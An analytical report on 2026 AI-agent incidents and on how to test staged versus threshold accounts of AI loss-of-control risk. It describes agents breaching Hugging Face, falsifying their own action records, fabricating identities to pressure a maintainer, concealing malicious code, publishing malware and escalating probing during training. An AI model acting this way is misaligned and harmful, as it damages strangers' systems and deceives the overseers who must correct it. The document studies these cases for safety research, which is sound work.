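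The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and told the police, before it knew whose agents were responsible. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, so Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason the attack stopped.

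### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute gave seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

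The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox. They exceeded the scope of their task, and nobody had explicitly told them to leave real people alone. The activity lasted up to three days before security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

By then the maintainer had refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects on real systems. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

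### Anthropic's models and the Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs, involving three models, in which Claude gained access to the live systems of three organisations. An outside company hosted the tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet by mistake.

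The earliest of these runs was in April, so it went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to strangers. Nobody seems to have intervened during the runs.

Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it decided that the setting was staged and went ahead. It behaved worse because it mistook real systems for part of a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one.

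In the Medicare case, TechRadar reported that 84 days passed before OpenAI notified Australia. That figure includes any delay in noticing the activity as well as any delay in reporting it. It doesn't show who stopped the activity or what harm followed, so any rating of this case is provisional.

### Four incidents on three scales

The ratings in this table are original to this report. They use Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, which depend mainly on cost, and the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, which run from 0 to 5.

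| Incident | Apollo Research's degree | Warning level | On a threshold account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Deviation | 3 (doubtful) | below the threshold, though isolation failed |
| AI Security Institute | Deviation | 3 (doubtful) | below it; one person's refusal was enough |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Deviation | 2 (doubtful) | below it; reveals little about the models' aims |
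| Medicare portal | Deviation (provisional) | 2 (provisional) | below it |

The first three ratings on Apollo Research's scale are fairly certain. A Bounded Loss of Control starts at about $1.4 billion, and the known damage is far below that. If the Hugging Face breach cost $10 million, it would score 47 on the Playbook's scale, where the boundary is 62. Only the cost of OpenAI's delayed training runs might come close, but the delay was a precaution, not damage the agents did.

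The Hugging Face incident may not count as a Deviation because it persisted, and a Deviation is supposed to be relatively easy to contain. OpenAI rebuilt the software store and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI started shutting down the tests for good 22 days after the alert on 27 June, whereas the AI Security Institute needed an hour. A rating by cost does not show this difference.

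The warning levels are harder to apply. Analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology rated the first three incidents at Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and acquired resources without authorisation in all three cases. But they also found three indicators in the British case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' published scheme, two indicators in one system are a condition for Level 3, and three in a single case are a condition for Level 4.

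The Hugging Face breach also fits Level 4 in one respect, because the agents operated outside their limits and undermined safety mechanisms. They worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, all of it on a small scale.

Both incidents are at Level 3 in the table because people restored a safe state in each case, and Level 4 is meant to begin where they can no longer do so without destructive measures. Someone who ignored that threshold and applied only the conditions listed under each level could defend Level 4 for either incident.

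Anthropic's case is at Level 2 because the analysts found only one indicator in it. It might be Level 3, since the same pattern appeared in three models and harmed three organisations. However, a single faulty test environment made all of this possible, so it is closer to one incident than to several.

Level 1, which is for behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, seems wrong for the British case, because a test that reaches strangers is no longer controlled in the sense that matters to them. A stricter reader could still choose Level 1, since the AI Security Institute stresses that the incident happened in a controlled evaluation. One well-documented incident can plausibly be placed anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, so the level depends more on how the assessor reads the rules than on the incident.

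A threshold account avoids this problem because it puts all four incidents below the threshold. None of these agents could have taken power from humanity, so on Yudkowsky's argument, the fact that people stopped them is weak evidence about whether people could stop a system that was capable of it. His side can also point out that isolation failed against models well below the critical level, as Vinge would have expected. But a threshold account rates a three-day lapse the same as a ten-week one, so it doesn't help a company decide which of its practices to fix first.

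Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, suggests a simpler order based on human oversight: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. The article places recent disclosures on the "lower rungs". That is right for the British tests, which it discusses, because the first serious attempt to stop the agents worked. The Hugging Face breach belongs one rung higher, at failed intervention, because OpenAI's repairs in early July did not keep the agents contained.

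### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

In three Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano made the strongest claim about what the Hugging Face breach means. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and nobody can stop them. He sees a high risk of this within three years. He thinks the chance would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion.

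He argues that training produces models that want high scores and that cheat, lie and sometimes manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating can teach them to cheat more cleverly. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, the Hugging Face breach followed "almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

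The likeness is real, but the general course of the attack is weak evidence for it. Almost any serious break-in involves getting a foothold, stealing passwords, gaining wider access and hiding the traces. Thieves would take much the same steps, and so would agents that only wanted to pass a test. Stronger evidence would be something in the breach that would be surprising if the agents only wanted to raise their own scores.

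Some of the agents' behavior was closer to a takeover than looking up an answer is, because they were gathering general-purpose power for a group. METR found that agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information because these would be useful to the "swarm".

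The missing elements are also less remote than they sound. In the British tests, an agent invented identities when a person stood between it and its goal, and it considered adopting a new one when its code was challenged. This is arguably a small example of treating a person as an obstacle. But it happened in a different test, with a different company's model, so the two incidents should not be combined into one nearly complete takeover attempt.

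None of these four incidents, however, shows an ambition to take over, which is what separates a model that continues after its test ends from one that stops. Christiano's comparison is more convincing as a claim about capability and access than about ambition. The breach suggests that isolation and monitoring as good as OpenAI's in July would not contain a later model that did have that ambition.

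### How much the test conditions explain

Others see the incidents mainly as badly configured tests that ended with little harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In all three disclosed tests, some safeguards were off, the agents had some route to the internet, and nobody was monitoring them in real time.

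Impossible tasks also played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's scope. People who gave their agents solvable tasks, or a way to give up, might see much less of this behaviour.

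This explanation fits Anthropic's case best, because its models had been told that nothing they did was real. It fits the AI Security Institute's case less well. The institute reports that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The explanation fits OpenAI's case least. The agents there got online by breaking through barriers meant to stop them, not through a connection left open by accident, and several noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task.

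A faulty test can explain why an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but it only partly explains why the agent attacked it. People will keep making configuration mistakes, so calling the cause a misconfiguration is not reassuring by itself.

On 9 October, Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude outside these tests, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Eurasia Review reports that several of these happened in regular use and that their effects were minimal. The low harm supports the calmer view, although in the British case it depended partly on one maintainer reading the code carefully.

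### Whether the year shows escalation

The most cited evidence of a trend comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government backing. It counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour in ordinary use. In one example from Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a gym member's AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to make room for its user.

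The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a short web summary. This was 93.67 per cent more than in June, so June had 158. The summary also gives a total of 1,664 by August. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, although monitoring began in November 2025.

These figures make the July jump look less dramatic. If the total covers November to July, the seven months before June averaged about 171 incidents, and July was about 79 per cent above that average. If it covers only January to July, the five months before June averaged 240, and July was about 28 per cent above that. June was below average in both cases, unless many of the incidents date from August.

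Even a true rise in the count need not mean that agents are behaving worse. The project relies on people posting about incidents on X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers. The monthly count therefore depends on four things:

number of tasks × incidents per task × share that someone notices × share of those that someone posts.

If the first, third and fourth each rose by 25 per cent in a month, the count would rise by 95 per cent, almost exactly the reported increase, even if agents' behaviour did not change.

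Use has certainly grown. OpenAI reports that its own coding tools' share of its research computing rose a hundredfold in six months, which means it more than doubled every month on average. Use elsewhere must have grown far more slowly, but if it had grown as fast, a 94 per cent rise in incidents would mean that incidents per task had fallen slightly. The news from Hugging Face and OpenAI in the second half of July may also have made developers quicker to recognise incidents and post about them. On the other hand, the Observatory thinks it misses many cases, because its database includes only incidents that someone notices and posts about.

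A lost place in a gym class also adds as much to the count as a break-in at a hospital, so a rising count does not show that incidents are becoming more serious.

The laboratories' disclosures have a different bias. Anthropic's three cases came to light in late July because the company searched for them, but the earliest had happened in April. A chart ordered by disclosure date would show them as part of a sudden increase in July. The AI Security Institute is also auditing its past tests, so more old incidents may appear to be new.

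Searching for incidents also affects which companies seem to have a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the incidents cluster at OpenAI and Anthropic because both have crossed a shared capability threshold. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log them systematically. The cluster may partly reflect who has searched for incidents and published what they found. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If she is right, a month with few disclosed incidents would be weak evidence that few occurred.

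Comparisons that hold the test or the monitoring constant are more informative. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, but newer models got past it. This is good evidence that agents have become more persistent or more capable, though it comes from one company and one obstacle.

The British tests allow a comparison between models. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs of Mythos 5:

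| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so a single early lapse could account for several of the nine. The table also compares models tested in the same week, so on its own it cannot show change over time.

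The best evidence of escalation comes from OpenAI's training. The company applied the same kind of monitor throughout a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more frequent as training went on. More use, more searching for incidents or more disclosure cannot easily explain the increase, because the monitor examined a fixed set of records after the event.

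OpenAI adds that training rewarded some of the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. If so, the small cheats in May helped to cause the break-in as well as giving warning of it. That would be an example of one level of misalignment making the next more likely, which is the claim staged accounts depend on most and the hardest one to support. But this is one model at one company, and OpenAI presents the effect only as a possibility.

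Nobody can yet say whether the same is happening in ordinary use, because the published figures rarely include the number of tasks. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did include it. Agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs, and took unsanctioned actions in one in 12 of the institute's. These rates are not a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were, because Anthropic searched a huge and varied set of tests for one serious kind of breach, while the institute counted every out-of-scope action in a single hard challenge with internet access.

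## How a level-based framework can be tested and found false

The incidents of 2026 do little to settle whether AI risk rises in stages or depends on crossing a threshold, because both kinds of account predict such incidents. The accounts differ on what the incidents imply about later systems.

| What people might observe | Staged account | Threshold account | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents before any catastrophe | expected | likely, but hard to interpret | yes |
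| More incidents as people use more AI | expected | expected | yes |
| Smooth growth in AI capability | expected | possible right up to the threshold | yes |
| Minor incidents in a group of systems | make worse incidents there more likely | reveal little about the critical system | no |
| A safeguard's record on weaker systems | a fair guide to the next system | a fair guide until the threshold, then worthless | only below the threshold |
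| Serious but recoverable failures before an irreversible one | expected, with time to respond | may never happen | no |
| An irreversible loss of control | nobody can correct it afterwards | nobody can correct it afterwards | yes |

The threshold column mostly follows If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares AI to nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron releases, on average, slightly fewer than one more, and runs away if it releases slightly more than one, although the physics of each collision is the same. So a smooth curve of AI progress is not evidence against a threshold. The page adds that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Its case for human extinction, like Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, does not depend on a fast takeoff, so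 a test that ruled out a fast takeoff would not refute that case.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that any warnings will be unclear. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and a disaster that people survive will probably involve a much weaker system than the one they should fear. This makes the threshold account hard to test. A staged account should be easier to test, but only parts of it can be false.

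### Labels and claims

A level-based framework can be tested if it includes claims about order or cause. For example, if someone claims that Level 2 comes before Level 3, or that a Level 2 incident makes a Level 3 incident more likely, observers can look for evidence that contradicts the claim. The classification itself cannot be false, because it only defines categories. Apollo Research can define a Deviation however it likes, and critics can at worst call the definition useless for studying AI risk.

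Cancer staging combines definitions with testable claims. A tumour that has spread to distant organs is stage IV by definition, but survival data can test the claim that patients at stage IV usually die sooner than patients at stage III. The committees that maintain the stages redraw them when the data contradict such claims.

A staged account of AI risk likewise needs labels that people apply consistently and at least one claim that evidence could show to be false. All numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

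### Agreement between raters

Suppose two people independently rate 100 incidents and choose the same level for 80 of them. This sounds good, but most incidents are mild, so two raters who often choose the lowest level will often match by luck. Suppose that if someone shuffled each rater's answers at random, the two would still match on 60. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

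kappa = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5.

The raters' kappa was 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). With only 100 incidents, this estimate could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

Whether 0.5 is good enough depends on what the levels are for. It may be enough for a rough picture of which problems are common. But if a company must withdraw a model at Level 3, and raters disagree mostly about whether incidents belong at Level 2 or Level 3, then whether the model is withdrawn will often depend on who rates the incident. For ordered levels, a weighted version of kappa is better, because it treats a disagreement between Levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between Levels 1 and 2. The AI Security Institute's incident would lower the weighted score, since careful readers of the Institute for Security and Technology's rules could place it anywhere from Level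 1 to Level 4.

The raters should not know how each case ended. A rater who knows that an agent later broke into a company will tend to judge the agent's earlier behaviour more harshly. The levels would then seem to predict the break-in because knowledge of it had influenced the ratings.

Poor agreement between raters undermines every other test of a framework, though it doesn't make the framework false. An incident that seems to skip a level, for example, may just have been rated carelessly. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the levels matter, because raters can also agree on irrelevant properties, such as the number of letters in each agent's name.

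### Cases that skip a level

Suppose investigators trace 40 serious incidents back to their beginnings and find that six went from Level 1 to Level 3 without passing through Level 2. Those six would refute the claim that incidents always pass through the levels in order, but not the claim that they usually do.

| Claim | Skips in 40 cases that would refute it | Do six skips refute it? |
|---|---|---|
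| No case skips a level | 1 | yes |
| At most 5% of cases do | 5 | yes |
| At most 10% do | 8 | no |
| At most 20% do | 13 | no |

Apart from the first row, the table uses a common statistical convention. A number of skips refutes the claim if, were the claim true, that many or more would occur less than one time in 20. For example, if exactly 10 per cent of all cases skip a level, investigators who trace 40 cases will find six or more skips about one time in five, so six skips would not refute the 10 per cent claim. They would find eight or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so eight skips would refute it.

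The framework's designers have to choose the claim before anyone traces the cases. Otherwise, having seen the six skips, they could set the limit at 10 per cent so that the order survived, or a critic could set it at 5 per cent so that it failed. The choice should depend on what the levels are for. If a government plans to step in at Level 2, its plan fails in every case that skips Level 2. It might tolerate this in 10 per cent of cases if Level 3 means an expensive nuisance, but not if it means many deaths.

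To test whether AI systems move through the levels in order, researchers also have to define what counts as skipping a level. Suppose staff check an agent once a week, and it spends ten minutes at Level 2 between checks. The records would show that it skipped Level 2, although it didn't. But for anyone who hoped to respond at Level 2, ten minutes is no better than a skip. A useful claim about order would therefore include a minimum time, for instance that at least 90 per cent of cases spend a week or more at each level.

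Even careful investigators may undercount skips. If they know that a case ended badly, they will look hard for earlier signs of trouble and may count a trivial one as Level 2.

Some routes to disaster may not begin at the lowest level. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an illustrative sequence from a hazardous use of AI to an existential outcome, and note that a pathway may enter it at a later stage. For example, someone who deliberately uses an obedient AI to attack a power grid can cause great harm without any earlier misaligned behaviour. A framework may reasonably exclude such cases, but its designers should state the exclusion before they start counting cases. Otherwise they can dismiss any counterexample as outside the framework's scope.

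### Whether one level raises the rate of the next

The claim that reaching one level makes the next more likely can be tested only if no level includes another by definition. For example, Level 1 could mean that an agent crosses a limit its operator set, and Level 2 that an agent is still running ten minutes after operators order it to stop. Operators regularly practise stopping their agents, so they can discover a Level 2 failure whether or not the agent has reached Level 1.

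Suppose researchers follow many agents and count failed stops per week of operation. They find 20 failures in 10,000 weeks among agents with no earlier Level 1 incident, and 12 in 2,000 weeks among agents that have had one. The rate is three times as high after a Level 1 incident. With so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6, but it is probably above 1. This seems to support the staged account until the researchers separate weaker models from stronger ones:

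| Models | Failed stops with no earlier Level 1 incident | Failed stops after a Level 1 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 9 in 9,000 weeks | 1 in 1,000 weeks |
| Stronger | 11 in 1,000 weeks | 11 in 1,000 weeks |
| All | 20 in 10,000 weeks | 12 in 2,000 weeks |

Within each group, a Level 1 incident makes no difference. The threefold ratio appears only because stronger models are harder to stop and account for more of the weeks after an incident. Level 1 incidents would still be a useful warning if nobody had measured how strong the models were, but preventing them would not make any model easier to stop. If the rates after an incident had stayed three times as high within each group, the claim would have passed a much harder test.

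Even then, some other difference between the agents might explain the result. To learn more, a company could train two copies of the same model, reward small violations in only one, and compare how often each commits larger violations in a sealed environment. This would test OpenAI's suggestion that rewarding a model's early probing may have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Withdrawn agents and unfinished cases

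Counting how many agents move from Level 1 to Level 2 can be misleading, because companies withdraw some agents first and studies end while others are still running. Statisticians handle this with a multi-state model, which estimates a separate rate for each possible move between states. When any of several outcomes, such as escalation or withdrawal, can end the same period, their rates are called competing hazards.

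*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses a competing-hazards model for agents working on a single task. On each attempt, an agent can complete the task as approved, stop safely, escape its limits or carry on, up to a fixed number of attempts. The same mathematics works for levels, with weeks in place of attempts.

Suppose an agent at Level 1 has a 2 per cent chance of reaching Level 2 each week. If nothing else can happen to it, its chance of getting there within 20 weeks is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. Now suppose that the company also withdraws 18 per cent of its Level 1 agents each week, so that 20 per cent leave Level 1 one way or the other. The chance of reaching Level 2 falls to

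(0.02 ÷ 0.20) × (1 − 0.80^20) ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent.

Here 0.02 ÷ 0.20 is the share of departures that are escalations, and 1 − 0.80^20 is the chance that an agent leaves Level 1 at all within 20 weeks. An agent at Level 1 had the same weekly risk of escalating in both cases. The total fell from 33 to 10 per cent because the company withdrew most of the agents before they could escalate, so the fall doesn't show that Level 1 had become less of a warning. If the company stopped withdrawing them, perhaps because it was racing a competitor, the total would go back to 33 per cent.

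Agents still at Level 1 when the study ends are censored cases, meaning researchers know only that they have not escalated yet. This causes no bias if the researchers chose the end date in advance. But if the company handed suspicious-looking agents to another team and stopped sharing their records, the missing agents would be the ones most likely to escalate, and the estimated rate would be too low. Concealment by the agents themselves has a similar effect.

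Bouke also divides the chance of an escape into the chance that the agent tries to cross a boundary and the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. If an agent tries in 10 per cent of runs and succeeds in a fifth of those, it escapes in 2 per cent. Tighter permissions might halve that to 1 per cent without making the agent less likely to try. A staged account needs the first figure as evidence of misalignment and the second as evidence of weak containment, so companies have to record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Bouke cautions that the division is imperfect, since what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings make possible.

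### Evidence that favours one account

Evidence can support a staged account without counting against a threshold account. Choosing between them requires an event that is more likely under one than the other.

Suppose a company uses results from its last three models to predict how often the next one will get past a monitor, and publishes the prediction with a margin of error. A believer in stages gives it a 90 per cent chance of being right. A believer in a threshold gives it 50 per cent, because the next model might be past the threshold. If the prediction is right, the odds shift towards stages by

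0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8.

Someone who began undecided would then think the staged account about 64 per cent likely. A wrong prediction would be more informative, multiplying the odds in favour of a threshold by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The same person would then think the threshold account about 83 per cent likely.

Six correct predictions in a row would multiply the odds by about 34 if each were an independent test. But if the believer in a threshold thought the models were still well below it, they might give each prediction an 80 per cent chance. Six successes would then multiply the odds by only about 2.

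Evidence that is equally likely under the staged and threshold accounts cannot favour either one. If a minor incident this month has a 95 per cent chance under each account, its occurrence multiplies the odds between them by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and leaves the odds unchanged. A list of a thousand such incidents therefore cannot show that the staged account is right. The list may still be important for other reasons, such as persuading a company to improve its security.

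Real disagreements can be hard to test. In November 2021, Christiano exchanged predictions with Yudkowsky, who expected AI progress to be less smooth than he did. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. If their estimates were exactly 8 and 16 per cent, a gold would double the odds that Yudkowsky's view was right, but no gold would improve the odds for Christiano's by only about a tenth. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold might raise his estimate of a sudden, or "hard", takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

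In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter on the post thought that Yudkowsky had come close to winning the bet, but doubted that the result met its exact terms. Even a clear win would be weak evidence about whether danger has a threshold, since a model can be very good at mathematics without being hard to control. Christiano also conceded that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the Olympiad for observers to change their minds much.

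They had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but they found no clean disagreement that would be resolved in time. In the comments, Christiano offered a 25 per cent chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

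Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider this kind of difficulty a serious fault in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory is effectively unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They also doubt that a sharp line separates AI that people can correct from AI that they cannot. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can learn from mistakes. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the book being wrong.

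The online essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold. A comment on the essay replies that the gap is between failures people can learn from and one that "kills the observer". This is again the argument about the first critical try, which comes no matter how gradually AI improves.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress makes the last step safe. But if every incident below the threshold is compatible with the threshold account, those incidents cannot count in its favour either. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some incidents, including cases where models blackmailed people or cheated at coding, as evidence for a related theory that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do such things too. Settling that dispute about AI drives would not show whether the danger comes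 in stages.

Barnett and colleagues' own view is easier to test. They say that AI systems became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found problems while the systems were in use and fixed them. If this process keeps working, newer models should be easier to control than older ones. The evidence from 2026 partly contradicts this prediction, since newer OpenAI models got past a barrier where earlier ones had given up.

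### The level nobody can learn from

None of these tests reaches the top of a scale that ends in human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction cannot serve as the endpoint of an experiment. A few years of observation also cannot confirm that a loss of control is permanent, because people might regain control later.

A record of lower-level incidents with no catastrophe can put an upper limit on the rate of escalation, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose there have been 300 incidents and none led to a top-level event. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no top-level events. The record is therefore evidence against rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but it does not rule out lower rates. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least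 one top-level event in the next 300 incidents would be about 95 per cent.

Even this weak limit holds only if the incidents are independent and comparable. If the 300 came from only 30 separate faults, each repeated ten times, they would count as roughly 30 cases, and the limit would rise to nearly 10 per cent. If only 20 of the incidents involved systems capable of causing a catastrophe, the limit would be about 14 per cent. If none did, as defenders of a threshold believe of today's incidents, the record would provide no evidence about systems that could.

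Bouke treats independence as an assumption that needs its own evidence, because agents may share a model, an environment or a difficult task. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of escaping. If they are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 per cent. If they always escape together, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but any escape would involve all 100 agents.

The record also has a bias that more data cannot remove. People can only record catastrophes that someone survived, so the record will never include a human extinction, no matter how high the risk was.

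Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring the steps that come before a catastrophe. Researchers could estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often they preserve or restore essential services after a disruption. If people detect a behaviour in time in 90 per cent of tests and stop it in 80 per cent of those, they fail to stop it in 28 per cent of all tests (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28). A company can reduce that figure without knowing the probability of extinction.

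Such estimates have to specify the tasks, the set-up, the period of observation and what counts as success. Researchers also need a comparison without the intervention, because an agent that stopped after someone intervened might have stopped anyway. The results may not apply to a more capable system, and a local network's recovery is poor evidence that a whole civilisation would recover. Tests can therefore support the middle levels of a staged account, but extending it to the top level will always depend partly on argument.

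### Five tests for continuity or rupture

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests for the broader question of whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, such as electricity and computing, or break with it.

| Test | Evidence for continuity | Evidence for a rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | simple scaling models keep predicting AI performance | the predictions suddenly fail in many fields |
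| Self-improvement | no such loop without human oversight | AI substantially improves its own training, testing or use without human oversight |
| Governance | audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm | harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | computing power, energy and data still limit AI | abundant computing power and synthetic data remove those limits |
| Social adjustment | jobs, schools and law adapt within years | change overwhelms them within months |

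(Makrehchi doesn't spell out the continuity result for self-improvement, but it follows from the other.)

The tests specify what evidence would support each side. The governance test is the most useful for a staged account because it compares the growth of harm with people's ability to reduce it. Anthropic's handoff figures do not meet the self-improvement test, since people still supervised the work that Claude led.

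However, the tests have no numerical thresholds, so people could still argue about the results. Nothing specifies how many failed forecasts make a rupture, or what to conclude if society takes 18 months to adapt. Nor is there a rule for combining the results if three tests favour continuity and two favour a rupture. Makrehchi would not regard a split result as a problem, because he prefers to ask where AI is on both curves and concludes that it is both a continuation and a break. That conclusion may be sensible, but it is compatible with almost any result.

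The forecastability test can also miss a danger threshold. Forecasts based on scaling might keep predicting test scores accurately even as an AI system became able to evade its overseers. In the nuclear example, a physicist could predict the number of neutrons per collision perfectly on both sides of the threshold.

Makrehchi also argues from history that no true singularity has ever happened. He lists seven great changes, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that societies absorbed them all. But seven cases without an exception are still consistent with a singularity in up to about 35 per cent of such changes. The cases may also be a poor comparison with AI, because the printing press and the Black Death could not make plans or improve themselves. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison for irreversible harm, but Makrehchi says that AI spreads much more easily.

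A simpler approach is to state what would make each step of an argument fail. In an online forum post, one person divided the case for taking loss of control seriously into four steps, gave each a "breaks if" condition, and promised to concede publicly any step that broke.

### A checklist for two frameworks

The same questions can be put to any staged account. Two of the frameworks give quite different answers:

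| Question | Apollo Research's three degrees | Institute for Security and Technology's five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Could two raters agree? | usually, if they accept the same cost estimate | often not, because it is unclear how many conditions must hold |
| Does each level measure one thing? | no, cost stands for both severity and persistence | no, the levels combine spread, concealment, harm and more |
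| Must lower levels come first? | no | implied, but with no limit on skips |
| Does one level make the next more likely? | left to later research | assumed, but without measured rates |
| What would count against it? | dangerous systems staying under control for a stated period | rises in level that do not precede worse incidents per task |
| Can anyone test the top level? | no | only after control has largely failed |

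Apollo Research presents its degrees as a taxonomy, which can be useless but not false. It also claims that a state of vulnerability very likely leads to a loss of control eventually, and that claim could be false. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and Apollo Research allows that monitoring and emergency plans might prevent a loss of control indefinitely. Ten years without one would therefore fit the claim, whether those measures had worked or the loss of control was still to come. To make the claim testable, Apollo Research would have to predict how often systems in this state will get out of control over a fixed period, with and without those measures.

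The Institute for Security and Technology makes a bolder claim by treating its levels as warnings, because a warning level is useful only if worse events become more likely as it rises. Its analysts could test this with past incidents. They would first have to decide which conditions each level requires, then have raters who do not know the outcomes assign levels to incidents from the first half of a year. If systems with incidents rated Level 3 did not cause serious incidents more often per task in the second half than equally capable systems with incidents rated Level 2, the distinction between those levels would have failed as a warning.
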